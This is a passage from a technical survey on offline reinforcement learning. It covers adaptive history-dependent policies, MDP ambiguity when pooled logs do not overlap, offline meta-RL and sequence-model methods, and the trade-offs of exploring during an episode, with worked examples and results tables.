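All of these results concern learners that can collect data. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that a learner with only a log needs a history-dependent policy even if a single MDP produced every record. The log never determines that MDP completely, so many remain possible. With a prior P(M) over MDPs and a dataset D, the learner's uncertainty is P(M | D) ∝ P(M) P(D | M), and its objective is

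J_Bayes(π) = E[ V_M(π) ], averaged over M drawn from P(M | D).

This has the same form as the averaged value J, with possible worlds in place of environments and the posterior in place of p(c). So in general the best policy depends on the history. The paper proves that the best Markov policy can do far worse, no matter how pessimistic it is.

One of its examples is a driver whose log contains many trips on main roads and few on side streets. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and the side street is equally likely to be clear, taking 20 minutes, or blocked, taking 60. A pessimistic policy takes the main road. A driver who tries the side street and turns back if it is blocked, arriving after 35 minutes in that case, averages 27.5 minutes.

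Their algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions Q_k, each of which represents one hypothesis about the MDP. A weight b_k says how well each hypothesis has fitted the current episode. The algorithm avoids learning transition probabilities by measuring fit through the Bellman error:

b_k ← b_k · exp( −[ Q_k(s, b, a) − (r + γ Q_k(s′, b, a′)) ]² ), then rescale.

If one value function is off by 0.1 and another by 1, their equal weights become 73% and 27%. During training, the policy receives many random weightings b and learns to maximise Σ_k b_k Q_k(s, b, a) for each. At test time, the weights start equal and change during the episode.

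In a task with four doors, where a photograph shows which one is open, the adaptive policy often succeeded when only one member of the ensemble read the photograph correctly. A pessimistic policy usually failed in that case. The results on Procgen mazes, which are success rates averaged over four runs, are less clear-cut.

| Method | 200 mazes: training | 200 mazes: unseen | 1,000 mazes: training | 1,000 mazes: unseen |
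|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value function | 96% | 24% | 93% | 75% |
| Pessimistic ensemble | 96% | 23% | 93% | 75% |
| APE-V | 97% | 31% | 92% | 79% |

The gain with 200 mazes is about two standard errors, and the gain with 1,000 is too small to distinguish from noise. On simulated robots, APE-V scored higher than the pessimistic method it builds on in one walking task (82.9 against 78.7) but lower in a hopping task (98.5 against 101.8). Ghosh and colleagues attribute the small gains to datasets that are consistent with few distinct hypotheses.

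This approach doesn't solve the problem of pooled data on its own, because each hypothesis in its posterior is a single MDP. If the data come from several environments, the single MDP that best fits the individual steps is the average MDP. As the dataset grows, the posterior concentrates on the average MDP and the ensemble members converge. The policy then has nothing left to adapt to, so it never flips the coin. Avoiding this requires each hypothesis to be a set of environments with their probabilities.

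Two later works extend the argument for adaptive policies. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also conditions its policies on the full history. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes that offline training should preserve a policy's ability to explore and correct itself if the policy will keep learning after deployment.

### When the history reveals the logger

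A simpler way to get a history-dependent policy is to train a sequence model on the log and let it learn the inference. With context-blind loggers, the model's implicit belief converges to the right one. With context-aware loggers, it converges to

b(c) ∝ p(c) Π_h π_log,h(a_h | s_h, c) P_{c,h}(r_h, s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h),

which contains the loggers' action probabilities. Past actions really are evidence about the environment in the log. At deployment the policy chooses the actions itself, and they are no longer evidence of anything.

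Suppose that episodes in the Simpson example last several decisions, and that the loggers again choose a 90% of the time in the easy environment and 10% in the hard one. An agent tries a twice, succeeding once and failing once. Both environments produce that result with probability 0.8 × 0.2, so the correct odds are even. But in the log, two choices of a are 81 times as likely in the easy environment as in the hard one. A third choice of a raises that ratio further, so a model trained on the log predicts that it will succeed 80% of the time, although the true chance is 50%.

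Dorfman and colleagues describe an extreme form of this problem, which they call MDP ambiguity. In their example, a robot must find a goal hidden somewhere on a semicircle and gets a reward only near it. The data come from agents that each trained on one goal and learned to walk straight to it. No agent visits another agent's goal, so the data fit many environments with one goal each just as well as one environment with rewards all along the semicircle, where the agents preferred different spots. Even unlimited data of this kind couldn't distinguish the two. Under the second explanation, a policy doesn't need to search, because it can get a reward anywhere on the semicircle.

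The data rule this out if, for every two environments, some state-action pair on which they differ appears in both logs. The two-door example fails this condition if the logger in each environment knows which door opens and always uses it. The pooled log then shows each door opening every time it is tried. A policy trained on this log picks a door, and if the door doesn't open, the log contains no example of that situation.

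Dorfman and colleagues propose two remedies:

- **Policy replaying** changes how the data are collected. In each environment, the collector runs the policies of all the loggers in random order, so that actions no longer identify the environment.
- **Reward relabelling** works on an existing log, but only if the environments differ solely in their rewards and those reward functions are known. It copies a trajectory and replaces its rewards with those another environment would have given.

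In seven simulated tasks, the remedies made little difference where the logs overlapped, but performance was poor without them where the logs didn't. In the semicircle task, a robot trained without relabelling wrongly concluded that the reward was at the first point it visited on the semicircle. A robot trained with relabelling searched along the semicircle in the first episode and walked directly to the goal in the second, which none of the logged agents did. It also beat PEARL, which was allowed to train online but acts on one sampled guess about the goal at a time and doesn't plan a search.

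In a version with a four-legged robot, the variety of the data mattered more than pessimism. The average return was 172 when the logged episodes started throughout a large region and 99 when they all started at one point. Adding pessimism through conservative Q-learning raised these scores to 176 and 112, but both increases were within the margin of error.

### Recent sequence models and meta-learning

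Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy on many tasks (here, environments) so that it adapts quickly to a new one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that methods that train offline and adapt online generally make extra assumptions about how the data were collected, which limits their use. Most of the newest methods still make such assumptions.

Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to turn a set of transitions into a vector z that summarises the task. A world model uses z to predict several steps ahead in a compressed version of the state, and both networks are trained to reduce the prediction errors. A policy trained with implicit Q-learning then takes the compressed state and z as input. A common alternative, contrastive learning, only trains z to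 be similar within a task and different between tasks. Since each task has its own logger, z can meet that goal by encoding which logger collected the data. Predicting outcomes given the action encourages z to encode the dynamics instead, although it can't remove the ambiguity if the logs don't overlap.

Their Theorem 3.1 extends the simulation lemma. With rewards of at most R_max in size, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

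ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_R and ε_P are errors in rewards and transitions. Each is the sum of three parts, from compressing the state, from fitting the world model and from inferring the task. At γ = 0.9, an inference error that shifts the transition probabilities by 0.02 adds up to 1.8, out of a largest return of 10.

Nakhaei and colleagues used 20 training tasks per benchmark, ten similar test tasks, and ten test tasks with settings outside the training range. For each training task, a separate agent supplied 1,000 trajectories from all stages of its learning, from random to near-expert play. The random early play probably makes these logs overlap, unlike the semicircle logs. They report significantly better results on new tasks than earlier methods, both with and without data from the new task. The method still requires knowing which trajectories belong to the same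 task, and a pooled log doesn't record that.

*In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. Its system, I-TAP, compresses each observation and the next few actions into a short stack of discrete codes. A transformer learns to predict the next codes from the recent ones, so its predictions depend on what the episode has revealed about the hidden factors. At each decision, a tree search samples several futures from the transformer and picks the action with the best average return. The search lets the system depart from the logged behaviour, which sequence models otherwise tend to copy. The system also withholds the long-run return from the transformer, because that number depends on luck and on the skill of the policy that logged the data.

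I-TAP matched or beat strong offline methods on simulated robots whose dynamics changed from episode to episode, and on a robotic hand with partial observations. Its results depended on choosing a suitable history length. The codes in that history include the logged actions, so a context-aware logger could mislead the transformer in the way described above.

Ada-Diffuser, from Feng and colleagues, allows the hidden factor to change during the episode. Theorem 1 shows that four consecutive observations, including one from the next step, determine the distribution over the hidden factor up to a renaming of its values. The main condition is that different values of the factor produce distinguishable transitions. The system estimates the factor from these short windows and passes the estimate to a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. The researchers report improvements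 across 23 settings in eight environments.

The theorem concerns what can be learned about the distribution from unlimited data, and it doesn't imply that four steps reveal the environment. With the 55% and 45% coins, the correct distribution gives odds of only 2.2 to 1 in favor of the 55% coin after four heads in a row.

### The cost of finding out

Even a perfect belief helps only if enough of the episode remains to use it. The next table shows the coin game with other episode lengths.

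| Flips per episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy that learns from the flips | 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.04 | 2.38 |
| Coin known in advance | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

With one flip the agent has nothing to learn from, so its best choice is not to play, as in the average MDP. With three flips it earns 29% of what it would earn if it knew the coin, and with 20 flips it earns 79%. These coins are very different from each other, and telling the 55% and 45% coins apart would take far longer, though there would also be less to gain.

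Learning from the first flips means losing reward in some episodes. In the ten-flip game, the agent loses 0.62 on average with the 10% coin so that it can gain 2.71 on average with the 90% coin. Under a worst-case objective, it would not play. In a hospital, the same approach would give some patients a treatment that is wrong for them in order to learn from their response, which may be unacceptable even if it raises the average outcome.

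Adaptation also requires that the agent can correct its mistakes. If a wrong try in the two-door example ended the episode, every policy would average 0.5, and remembering the failure would be useless. The driver gains from trying the side street only because turning back is possible. In the ARDS fluid trial, the informative outcome is whether the patient is alive at day 90, which is known too late to correct the choice of fluids.

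A test before the first decision avoids all three drawbacks. In the coin game, it would be worth up to 0.15 per episode with one flip and 0.46 with ten. The bedside blood analysis for ARDS is such a test, but it causes an hour's delay.
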